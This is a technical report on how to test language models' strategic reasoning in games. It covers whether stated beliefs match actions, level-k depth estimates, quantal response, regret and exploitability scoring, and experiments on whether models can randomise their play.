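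The models would also have earned more by acting on the beliefs they stated, and this holds however we interpret the readout. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but the probability was much lower when it was labelled B. Listing B first did not remove the preference. An examiner should therefore repeat each question with the labels swapped before blaming an inconsistent choice on strategic reasoning.

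The gap was smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. These figures can understate inconsistency because they leave out cases where ignoring a bad forecast happened to raise its payoff. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little of the preference for particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues did not report the payoff comparison for those two models, so we don't know whether reasoning also closes the gap in larger games.

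For a stronger model, forming a belief about the opponent may now be harder than using it. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the reference best action in 66.7% of audited decisions, and in 96.3% when the researchers gave it a correct belief. This suggests that a more accurate belief would have fixed most of its mistakes. It doesn't show that the model calculated expected payoffs, because it may have been applying a simple rule about which way to move.

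### Does the stated belief drive the action?

If a system reports a belief of 70% and chooses budget, it may have failed to act on that belief, or acted correctly on a different one that it didn't report. Sobotka and colleagues point out that language models often give plausible explanations that have no causal connection to how they reached an answer. This is a serious objection that a consistency test alone can't answer.

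The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. A company that uses a pricing system's forecasts to decide whether to trust its prices needs the two to match. If they don't, the forecasts are a poor guide to what the system will do next, whatever caused the mismatch.

To find out whether the system reasoned badly, an examiner can infer a belief from its choices. In the two-seller game, the examiner could vary the payoff for being the only premium seller, normally 4, and tell the system that the rival doesn't know about the change. A seller who believes there is a 70% chance of a budget rival should choose premium whenever this payoff is above about 2.3. At 30%, the threshold rises to 8. If a system reports 70% but switches to premium only at 8, it is acting like a seller who believes 30%, so the fault is probably in its report rather than its reasoning. If it switches back and forth as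 the payoff rises, no single belief explains its choices.

Kingston and colleagues also tested whether models act on unstated beliefs that are more accurate than the ones they report. If a model did, its actions should fit the equilibrium posterior more closely than they fit its stated beliefs. They found little sign of this. Qwen's actions beat chance by 18 percentage points when scored against its stated beliefs and by 19 against the posterior, and the other two models showed similarly small differences. The test would not detect an unstated belief that was as inaccurate as the stated one.

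Researchers can also change a model's belief and see whether its action changes. Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push their decoded beliefs toward a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials, this moved the models' choices closer to how they played when they actually faced such an opponent, compared with 50% by chance. The decoded beliefs therefore influenced the models' actions, but fairly weakly. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

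Whichever method an examiner uses, the test works only if different beliefs call for different actions. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* found that correctly identifying the opponent mattered most when the best response was to cooperate. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds, but it learned to cooperate in return when it identified the opponent correctly. When defection was the best response, as it was against the random player mentioned earlier, the model's choices revealed little about its beliefs.

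### Testing the beliefs themselves

A system can pass every consistency check by choosing an action first and then reporting a belief that justifies it. Even an honest system can hold an absurd belief and act on it perfectly. In the two-seller game, a system can justify choosing either product by reporting a suitable belief, so consistency is a demanding test only if the examiner also checks the beliefs.

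Some beliefs are obviously wrong. A system contradicts itself if it gives a 70% chance of a budget rival when asked about budget and a 50% chance of a premium rival when asked about premium. The models that Kingston and colleagues tested sometimes gave positive probability to cards the opponent couldn't hold. In the larger poker game, this happened in 5% to 10% of their answers, although the prompt included an instruction to give such cards zero probability.

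Beliefs should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose a system knows that its rival is equally likely to be a type that goes budget 80% of the time or a type that does so 40% of the time. If the rival goes budget, the odds on the first type should double, because that type is twice as likely to do so. The probability of the first type rises from 50% to 67%, and the chance that the rival will go budget next time rises from 60% to 67%. Premium is the best response both before and after, so an examiner who watched only the actions could not tell whether the system had learned anything.

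Sobotka and colleagues measured updating by correlating, across many games, the change in a model's log odds after each observation with the change that Bayes' rule requires. By the tenth round, the correlation for decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were updating too little. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than the decoded beliefs in the early rounds, and also got worse over time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse more slowly.

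This measure covers only changes in belief, so a system that starts out 99% sure of one type for no reason, and then updates correctly, will score well. An examiner should also compare the forecasts with what rivals do. If a rival has gone budget in 14 of the last 20 rounds, a system that forecasts a 30% chance of budget needs a good reason, even if it then goes budget itself and passes the consistency check. Averaging the quadratic score over many forecasts shows whether the system beats simple alternatives, such as always forecasting 50% or the rival's past frequency.

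The examiner has to choose which forecasts to include before seeing the results. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a board game in which one piece is secretly the Regent, and a language model states how likely each candidate square is to hold it. Scoring only the forecasts made when the model captures a piece biases the sample, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the Regent. The researchers therefore also scored the forecasts from every turn, which gave them at least ten times as many forecasts.

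In a one-shot game against an unknown rival, the system has no record of play to learn from, so forecasts of 30% and 70% are both defensible in the two-seller game. An examiner can reject only forecasts that conflict with something the system knows. For example, if the system knows the rival's payoffs, the examiner can reject a confident prediction that the rival will choose a dominated action.

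## Inferring how deeply an AI reasons about others

A system with no record of its opponent's play can still predict the opponent's next move by considering how the opponent is likely to reason. Suppose each player in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the group's average. A player who expects the others to guess at random will expect an average of about 50, and so guess 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 will guess 22, and so on.

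Some tests use a system's choices to infer how many steps of reasoning about other agents it took, and treat that number as a measure of strategic ability. These tests can show how far a system can follow a chain of "they expect that I expect". But the number of steps is a poor measure of rationality, because the best number depends on how many the opponent takes.

### Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

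In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other players. Researchers usually assume it picks at random or takes some obvious option. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players guess 50 on average in the guessing game, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is rather implausible. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that depends only on their average, τ. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6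 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. Researchers estimate τ from a group's choices and report it as the average number of reasoning steps.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested models of this kind on ten datasets of human play. The behavioural models predicted people's choices better than Nash equilibrium did. Camerer and his colleagues had recommended setting τ, the average depth of reasoning, to 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it at between 0.51 and 0.59. A system that expects its human opponents to reason deeply will therefore often be wrong.

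### Errors and the precision parameter

The best of the existing models they tested combined levels with the idea that people make costly errors less often than cheap ones. The usual way to express this idea is the logit quantal response formula, which gives the probability of choosing an action a:

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over every available action b

Here u(a) is the action's expected payoff, and λ is a precision parameter. When λ is zero, the player chooses completely at random. As λ rises, the player comes closer to always choosing a best response.

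In the two-seller game, a seller who thinks there is a 70% chance of a budget rival loses 1.2 by going budget. With λ at 1, the formula predicts that the seller will make this mistake 23% of the time. If the seller puts the chance at 51%, the loss is only 0.06, and the predicted rate rises to 48.5%.

Suppose the examiner multiplies every payoff by ten, perhaps by listing them in dimes instead of dollars. The first mistake now costs 12, and with λ still at 1, the formula predicts it about six times in a million. λ would have to fall to 0.1 to describe the same behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this a problem because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its preferences. They add that the formula still makes sense if people play differently when the stakes are larger.

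An examiner therefore can't conclude from a higher estimated λ that a system was more careful in one game than in another. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes an experiment that rescaled payoffs to make expected earnings similar across games, partly so that estimates of λ would be comparable. Payoff scale may not be the only reason estimates differ. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) notes that they can differ by an order of magnitude between games, and suggests that some actions attract players simply because they stand out.

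### Games that separate the levels

A choice can reveal a player's level only if players at different levels choose differently. The two-seller game does not meet this condition. If a level-0 seller always goes premium, then a level-1 seller goes budget, a level-2 seller goes premium, and the choices keep alternating, so a premium seller could be at any even level.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar formally define a game as distinguishing reasoning levels 0 to K if players at different levels in that range always choose different actions.

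Their example of a failure is a game in which two players divide a pool of items, and each gets what it claims only if the claims are compatible. Suppose there are ten apples and a level-0 player claims seven. Level 1 claims the remaining three, and level 2 claims the seven that level 1 leaves. Level 2 therefore always makes the same claim as level 0. The game simplifies a negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024). *K-Level Reasoning* scored that game by who won and estimated depth from a separate guessing game, so the flaw doesn't undermine its depth estimates.

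Zhang and Sarkar also adapted the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to study level-k reasoning in people. In the original, two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn that number, plus 20 if it is exactly one below the other player's. In the new version, they choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that number, plus 24 if it is exactly two below the other player's or 8 if it is exactly one below. A model that has memorised the usual advice to undercut by one will choose badly in the new version.

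A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 70. Against 70, choosing 68 earns 68 + 24 = 92, while choosing 69 earns 77 and choosing 70 earns 70, so a level-1 player chooses 68. Likewise, a level-2 player chooses 66, and each further level subtracts 2 until level 10 reaches 50. The game can distinguish levels 0 to 10 because each makes a different choice.

But a system could get these answers by noticing the first step and repeatedly subtracting 2. To detect this, Zhang and Sarkar built a game with five players in a ring. Each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and earns it, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. Starting from 20, the levels choose:

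20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

The first three steps each subtract 3. If both neighbours choose 11, however, undercutting them with 8 earns only 18. Choosing 20 earns 20 with no bonus, and choosing 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, so the sequence jumps up to 18. A system that kept subtracting 3 would wrongly answer 8. Level 10 returns to 20, so the game can distinguish levels 0 to 9.

### Opponents described and opponents observed

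The experiment used these two games, an all-pay auction and a demand game. Four models faced opponents at ten levels, from 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the rest. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with the logit formula, after rescaling each game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a described opponent, then with an observed one at the highest precision they used (λ = 10):

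| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

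When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models were usually right, although Gemma 4 31B became less reliable when the answer required nine or ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated the individual replies correctly but tended to stop one step early on the longer chains. For example, stopping early against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game means choosing 60 instead of 58. The prompts described the shallower opponents in ordinary language but named the level of the deeper ones, so Sonnet's error may have come from the change in wording rather than the greater depth.

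Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer an opponent's level from its play sharply reduces accuracy in some games. The results for the auction and the demand game have another explanation, though. The answer key gives the best reply to an opponent who always makes the choice for its level, but the models observed recorded opponents who made errors, so the key was wrong for those opponents.

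In the demand game, two players each claim part of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to 20 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player claims 20 and a level-1 player claims 19, so the correct claim against level 1 in the answer key is 18. But a level-1 player loses very little by claiming slightly less than 19, and with λ at 10 the formula gives only a 41% chance that it claims 19. Against that opponent, a claim of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a claim of 15 earns 10.5. A model that responded well to the play it observed would therefore be marked wrong.

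The same problem is milder in the all-pay auction, where both bidders pay their bids and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. The key lists 2 as the correct bid against a level-1 opponent, but a bid of 2 earns 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns 8.1. The models' errors fit this explanation well. Their auction bids matched the key exactly in 10% to 18% of trials but were within one step of it in 78% to 90%. In the demand game, where the best reply to level 1 is three steps from the key, counting answers within one step as correct made almost no difference to the models' accuracy.

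In the modified 11–20 game, missing the bonus greatly reduces the payoff, so a level-1 opponent chooses 68 about 96% of the time. The answer key is then correct, and all four models scored above 80%. With λ at 1, the same opponent would choose 68 in only about a tenth of its records, and anyone would find its level hard to identify. Accuracy did fall at lower values of λ.

### One model, several depths

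If depth of reasoning were a stable ability, a model should show roughly the same depth in different games. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this with three games: guessing two thirds of the average in a group of 11, a two-player guessing game in which each player has its own multiplier and range of permitted numbers, and the original 11–20 game.

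They tested three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three trained to reason at length before answering (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). They collected 100 sets of responses per model and compared them with published data from people. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash could not calculate best responses in the two-player guessing game, so Kader and Lee left them out of it. These are the estimates of τ for the other models:

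| | Two thirds of the average | Two-player guessing | Original 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1-preview** | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| **People** | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models generally reason more deeply about strategy than standard models, and often more deeply than people. The comparison with standard models is reasonable, though the estimates are imprecise. The comparison with people depends heavily on the game. In the first game, people seem to take no steps and o1-preview more than four, but in the 11–20 game, people seem to take about two more steps than o1-preview. The people in each column were also different groups, and estimates for people ranged from 0 to 3 steps even within variants of the first game.

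Changing the multiplier from two thirds to four thirds reduced the estimated depth of reasoning from 4.42 to 0.95 for o1-preview, and to zero for all the other models. With the new multiplier, each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7 and then 88.9, and the equilibrium is 100. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had learned from texts in which the numbers almost always go down. If so, the high estimates in the standard version partly measure familiarity with the game.

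The 11–20 scores would make a system playing the equilibrium strategy look as if it were partly guessing. Kader and Lee allowed for levels 0 to 4, which choose 20 down to 16, and treated lower choices as random. But in equilibrium, a player chooses 15 a quarter of the time.

The paper first appeared in December 2024, and its October 2025 version adds Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and Sarkar's experiment uses newer models and less familiar games. Its results with opponents described in the prompt suggest that current models can follow much longer chains of reasoning than these estimates imply, at least when they are told where the chain starts and how long it is.

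There is also some disagreement about whether models reason more deeply with experience. When Kader and Lee had copies of each model play ten rounds of the guessing game with feedback, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the equilibrium. But a group whose members all start at 50 and then guess two thirds of the previous average will also come close, reaching 1.3 by the tenth round, even though they never reason more than one step ahead.

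In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a model's level stays fixed during a game. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models playing ten rounds of a public goods game, in which every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players. People's contributions decline over time, but the models' stayed flat or rose. This suggests that the models did not learn as people do, but it can't identify their level, because every level from 1 upwards makes the same choice. A player who cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

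### Why deeper is not more rational

The best level is one above the opponent's. In the modified 11–20 game, these are the earnings of players at different levels against a level-1 opponent, who chooses 68:

| Player's level | Choice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

The level-10 player earns less than the player who didn't think about the opponent at all. Its calculations may be correct, but it bases them on false assumptions about its opponent.

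Zhang and colleagues saw a hint of this when they prompted GPT-4 to reason to a chosen depth in a game where players try to guess 80% of the average guess. Against four opponents using an ordinary prompt, which the researchers treated as level 1, the model won 82% of rounds at level 2 and 77% at level 3. Against level-2 opponents, it won 52% at level 2 and 60% at level 3. They ran only ten games of ten rounds for each pairing, so these differences could be partly chance.

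A system that adapts to its opponents will also appear to reason at different depths. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess two thirds of the average against people and against other AI models. Of these, 21 changed their guess depending on the opponent, typically guessing 20 against people and 0 against AI models. A test would place the same model between level 2 and level 3 when it plays people, but grade it as an equilibrium player when it plays AI models. Kim interprets the change as a sign of self-awareness, but different expectations about people and AI systems would be enough to produce it.

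GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0 regardless of its opponents. A test of reasoning depth would rank it above the models that guessed 20 against people, although 20 is much closer to the guess that usually wins against a large group of people.

Results against real human choices also don't show the most advanced models winning more often. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) matched 20 models against records of people playing the guessing game. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, won 17% of its sessions, and no model won more. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. Even 17% may not be impressive, since it would be no better than chance in a group of six.

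A player's measured level also depends on what the examiner assumes about level 0. If a level-0 player in the modified 11–20 game picks at random from all 21 numbers, the best reply is 70, which earns 70 for certain, while 68 earns 69.5 on average. Level 1 then chooses 70 and level 2 chooses 68. A system that chooses 68 is therefore at level 2 under this assumption, but at level 1 if the examiner assumes that level 0 chooses 70.

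In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the prompts described the level-0 opponent as someone who would choose 70, but the records generated for it were random numbers. They warn that results for this opponent are not comparable between the two conditions. The answer key was 68 in both, so a model that saw the random records and correctly chose 70 got no credit. An examiner can avoid this problem by ignoring levels and marking against the best reply to the opponent's actual pattern of play.

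## Scoring by payoff lost, and testing randomised play

Scoring with an answer key, even a correct one, counts all wrong answers as equally bad, though some give up much more payoff than others. Against the error-prone level-1 opponents in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, for example, claiming 18 in the demand game gave up 4.6 on average, while bidding 2 in the auction gave up only 0.7.

An examiner can score an AI system by the payoff it loses. This is particularly useful in games where a good player randomises, because no single action is the right answer.

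### Regret and exploitability

Let u(s, t) be the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy s and its opponent plays strategy t, and let v(s, t) be the opponent's expected payoff. The agent's regret against that opponent is:

R(s, t) = the highest u(a, t) over every available action a − u(s, t)

To calculate regret, the examiner needs the agent's payoffs and the probability of each of the opponent's actions. This is easiest when the opponent is a fixed program, as in GENSTRAT. With human opponents, the examiner has to estimate the probabilities from records of play. The formula uses expected payoffs, so luck doesn't affect the score. A seller who goes premium against a rival that goes budget 30% of the time has a regret of 1.2, even in the rounds where it earns 4.

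If the examiner doesn't know how the opponent plays, they can assume the opponent uses an equilibrium strategy, t\*, and calculate R(s, t\*). This requires knowing both players' payoffs and finding an equilibrium. If there are several, the score depends on which one the examiner picks. In the two-seller game, premium has a regret of 0 in the equilibrium where the rival goes budget, and 3 in the one where the rival goes premium.

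Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by knowing the agent's strategy:

E(s) = the highest v(s, b) over every opponent strategy b − v\*

Here v\* is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The examiner needs to know v\*, the opponent's payoffs and the agent's whole strategy, including what it would do in situations that rarely arise. The opponent's gain equals the agent's loss in a two-player zero-sum game, but the two can be very different in other games.

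### Asymmetric matching pennies

Suppose Row wants to match Column's coin and Column wants to avoid a match, but Row earns more for matching on Heads. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row plays Heads with probability p, Column expects p from Tails and 1 − p from Heads, which are equal when p is 1/2. If Column plays Heads with probability q, Row expects 4q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, which are equal when q is 1/5. So in equilibrium, Row plays Heads half the time and Column plays Heads one fifth of the time. Row's average payoff is 0.8 and Column's is 0.5.

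Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff for matching on Heads rose from 4 to 9, Row would still play Heads half the time, but Column would play it only a tenth of the time.

Suppose Row plays Heads 70% of the time. If Column plays its equilibrium strategy, Heads and Tails both earn Row 0.8, so Row's regret is zero. But if Column knows how often Row plays Heads, it can always play Tails and earn 0.7, which is 40% more than its equilibrium payoff. Row's average payoff then falls to 0.3.

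| Row's chance of playing Heads | Regret against equilibrium Column | Column's gain from best-responding | Row's lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

When Column plays its equilibrium strategy, every Row strategy has zero regret, so testers can't use regret to distinguish between them. This happens whenever an opponent's equilibrium strategy makes all of a player's actions equally good.

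Percentage gains can be misleading because they depend on fixed payments that don't affect incentives. If Column also received a fixed payment of 1 for taking part, a gain of 0.2 would be 13% of its equilibrium payoff instead of 40%.

*ApproxED* (2023) defines "exploitability" differently from this report, as how much players can gain by changing their own strategies while the others keep theirs fixed. If Row plays Heads 70% of the time and Column plays its equilibrium mix, Column earns 0.62 and could gain 0.08 by switching to Tails. This report's definition gives 0.2, because it compares Column's best payoff with its equilibrium payoff of 0.5.

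### Equilibrium against maximin

Row's 50:50 equilibrium mix prevents Column from gaining, but it doesn't protect Row very well. If Column always plays Tails, Row averages 0.5 instead of 0.8. Column loses nothing, because it averages 0.5 whether it plays Heads or Tails.

Row can guarantee an average payoff of 0.8 by playing Heads one fifth of the time. It averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if Column plays Heads, and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if Column plays Tails. This mix is Row's maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed average payoff. Column's maximin strategy is to play Heads half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5.

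Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a game like this in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). If Row trusts Column to play the equilibrium, it has no reason to prefer a 50:50 mix to any other, but without that trust it would be safer playing Heads one fifth of the time. In *Value and Equilibrium* (2022), Sorin concludes that no strong argument supports equilibrium play when such a game is played only once.

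Harsanyi thought players in these games should use their maximin strategies. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Aumann and Maschler were less certain but preferred maximin.

One reply is that maximin play ignores what the opponent is likely to do. If Column also plays safe and mixes 50:50, Row could average 2 by always playing Heads, so its maximin strategy has a regret of 1.2. And if Column expects Row to play maximin, Column should always play Heads, and Row could earn 4 by anticipating this.

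Ismail adds a "trick" action to the pennies game to show how badly maximin can go wrong. Suppose either player can also opt out and earn 0, and anyone who plays Heads or Tails while the other opts out loses 0.01. Row's maximin strategy is then to opt out, because that guarantees 0 and everything else risks a small loss. But Column has little reason to opt out, because it can always average at least 0.5 by playing Heads or Tails if Row does too. Row would give up 0.8 to avoid losing 0.01, which makes sense only if it is about 99% sure that Column will opt out.

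Defenders of equilibrium also point out that every equilibrium gives each player at least its maximin guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, reply that what matters is the payoff a maximin player actually earns, which may exceed its guarantee. They prove that in some games both players do better when both use maximin than in any equilibrium. This result usually survives small changes to the payoffs, so these games aren't rare coincidences. Such robust examples exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three.

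Maximin also requires less information. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to find its maximin strategy, but needs to know the opponent's as well to find an equilibrium.

Aumann and Maschler's argument seems right as a criticism of equilibrium, but it doesn't make maximin the only rational choice. If Row has good evidence that Column plays Heads more than a fifth of the time, Row should play Heads. An examiner therefore shouldn't measure Row's irrationality in a one-shot game by its distance from a 50:50 mix.

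Exploitability matters more if the system will play many times against opponents who can learn its habits. Even then, the examiner should report the system's worst-case payoff alongside the opponent's gain. In the table above, Column gains more from Row's maximin strategy than from the 70% strategy, though Row loses no payoff by using the maximin strategy.

People don't consistently play either the equilibrium strategy or the maximin strategy. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two games in which maximin guarantees the equilibrium payoff. Neither strategy explained more than 53% of choices in either game.

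### Detecting a mixed strategy

An examiner can learn almost nothing about a mixed strategy from one action. If the row player plays Heads once, it might play Heads every time or only one time in five.

An examiner can ask a system directly for the probability it would give each action. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, people chose these probabilities themselves, and their choices were far from both the equilibrium and maximin strategies. But a system that can state a good mix may not be able to produce it, so the examiner also needs to observe repeated choices. This is easier with language models because each choice can come from a new conversation with no memory of the others.

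The smaller the departure the examiner wants to detect, the more choices the test needs. With n independent choices and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, or roughly 10 points for 100 choices. Suppose the examiner tests whether Row plays Heads half the time, using the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 70% requires about 50 choices, while the same chance of detecting 55% requires about 800. In the pennies game, a 55% rate would let Column gain 10%, so the examiner should decide beforehand whether a gain of that size matters.

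An exact binomial test gives the probability of a result at least as far from the expected frequency as the one observed, if the system is using the target mix. The examiner should vary the labels and order of the actions, and use a chi-square test to check whether the choice frequencies differ between versions. Without this test, a system that always picks the first action listed will appear to mix 50:50 if each action comes first in half of the prompts.

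If the system can see its earlier choices, the examiner also has to test whether each choice is independent of the earlier ones. A player who alternates between Heads and Tails plays each half the time, but an opponent can predict every move after the first. If the choices are independent and Heads has probability p, the player should switch actions at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for an even mix and 32% if p is one fifth. The examiner can also compare how often the system plays Heads after Heads with how often it plays Heads after Tails.

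Besides alternation, testers can check whether the number of Heads varies from one sequence to the next, as it should. Independent 50:50 choices produce exactly five Heads in ten only about a quarter of the time. If a system produces exactly five every time, its choices aren't independent, and an opponent who keeps count can predict the last one.

### "Do Language Models Mix?"

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether models can choose a good mix and whether they can carry out a mix chosen for them. The study used three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the commercial models was its developer's most capable.

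The models played both roles in a version of asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row chose Top or Bottom and Column chose Left or Right. Row's prize for matching on Top and Left was k times a base prize, where k was 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. If k were 5, subtracting the base prize from every payoff would give the pennies game above.

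The prompt listed both players' earnings and described a one-time decision against "another participant". It contained no instruction to randomise or to maximise earnings. Foster used twelve combinations of labels and listing order, and began a new conversation for each decision. With the base prizes combined, this gave 1,440 decisions per open-weight model and 360 per commercial model for each role and value of k.

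#### Choosing a mix

When the models reasoned before answering, they responded strongly to their own prizes. When k was 8, every model chose Top in at least 95% of its decisions as Row, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. When k was 2, neither action had an advantage, and the models almost always chose whichever came first in the prompt. They chose each action close to 50% of the time overall only because Foster had varied the order.

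The models could usually calculate the equilibrium. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku in the games where k was 4 or 8. In 45 of them, the model worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

In a one-time game, Top is the better action whenever Column plays Left more than 1/k of the time. When k was 4, Luna chose Left 33.6% of the time as Column, while Gemini never did. A Row player that always chose Top would therefore have no regret against Luna, but would earn only half of what it could against Gemini. Such predictable play becomes a problem when an opponent has already seen how other copies of the same model play.

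The wording of a game can also affect whether models reason about mixing. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models given a reworded but nearly identical version of asymmetric matching pennies were much less likely to reason about the equilibrium. Instead, they tried to guess the opponent's thinking, and their choices became erratic.

#### Producing a mix

In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned before answering chose the more likely letter almost every time. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never chose the less likely one.

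When the models were shown their previous choices, they chose in patterns instead of independently. When the target was 50%, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. When the target was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 ten-choice sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models decided for themselves whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. The table compares reasoning models with and without the tool. "Error" is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and the models' actual choice rates:

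| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Tool use in games with k at 4 or 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
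| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, all six models followed the stated probabilities about as accurately as the sample sizes allowed. By chance alone, even perfect randomisation would have shown an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones.

Even with the tool, neither model mixed its moves correctly in the game. Gemma could use the tool almost perfectly but rarely did when k was 4 or 8, so as Row it still chose Top nearly every time. Nemotron used the tool in most games, but often with the wrong probabilities. When k was 8, it chose Left as Column 30.6% of the time instead of 12.5%. A tester who saw only that both models remained exploitable would miss that they need different fixes, which are getting Gemma to randomise and getting Nemotron to use the right probabilities.

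To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, using one to choose the opponent's best response and the other to measure how much that response earned. Using the same replies for both would exaggerate the gain. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin will typically contain a few more of one side than the other, so a bet on the more frequent side would appear profitable if it were scored on those same tosses.

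The gains for Haiku and Luna with the tool were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that the models were safe from exploitation. Foster's upper limits for an opponent who knew their exact probabilities were 14.3% for Haiku and 18.5% for Luna.

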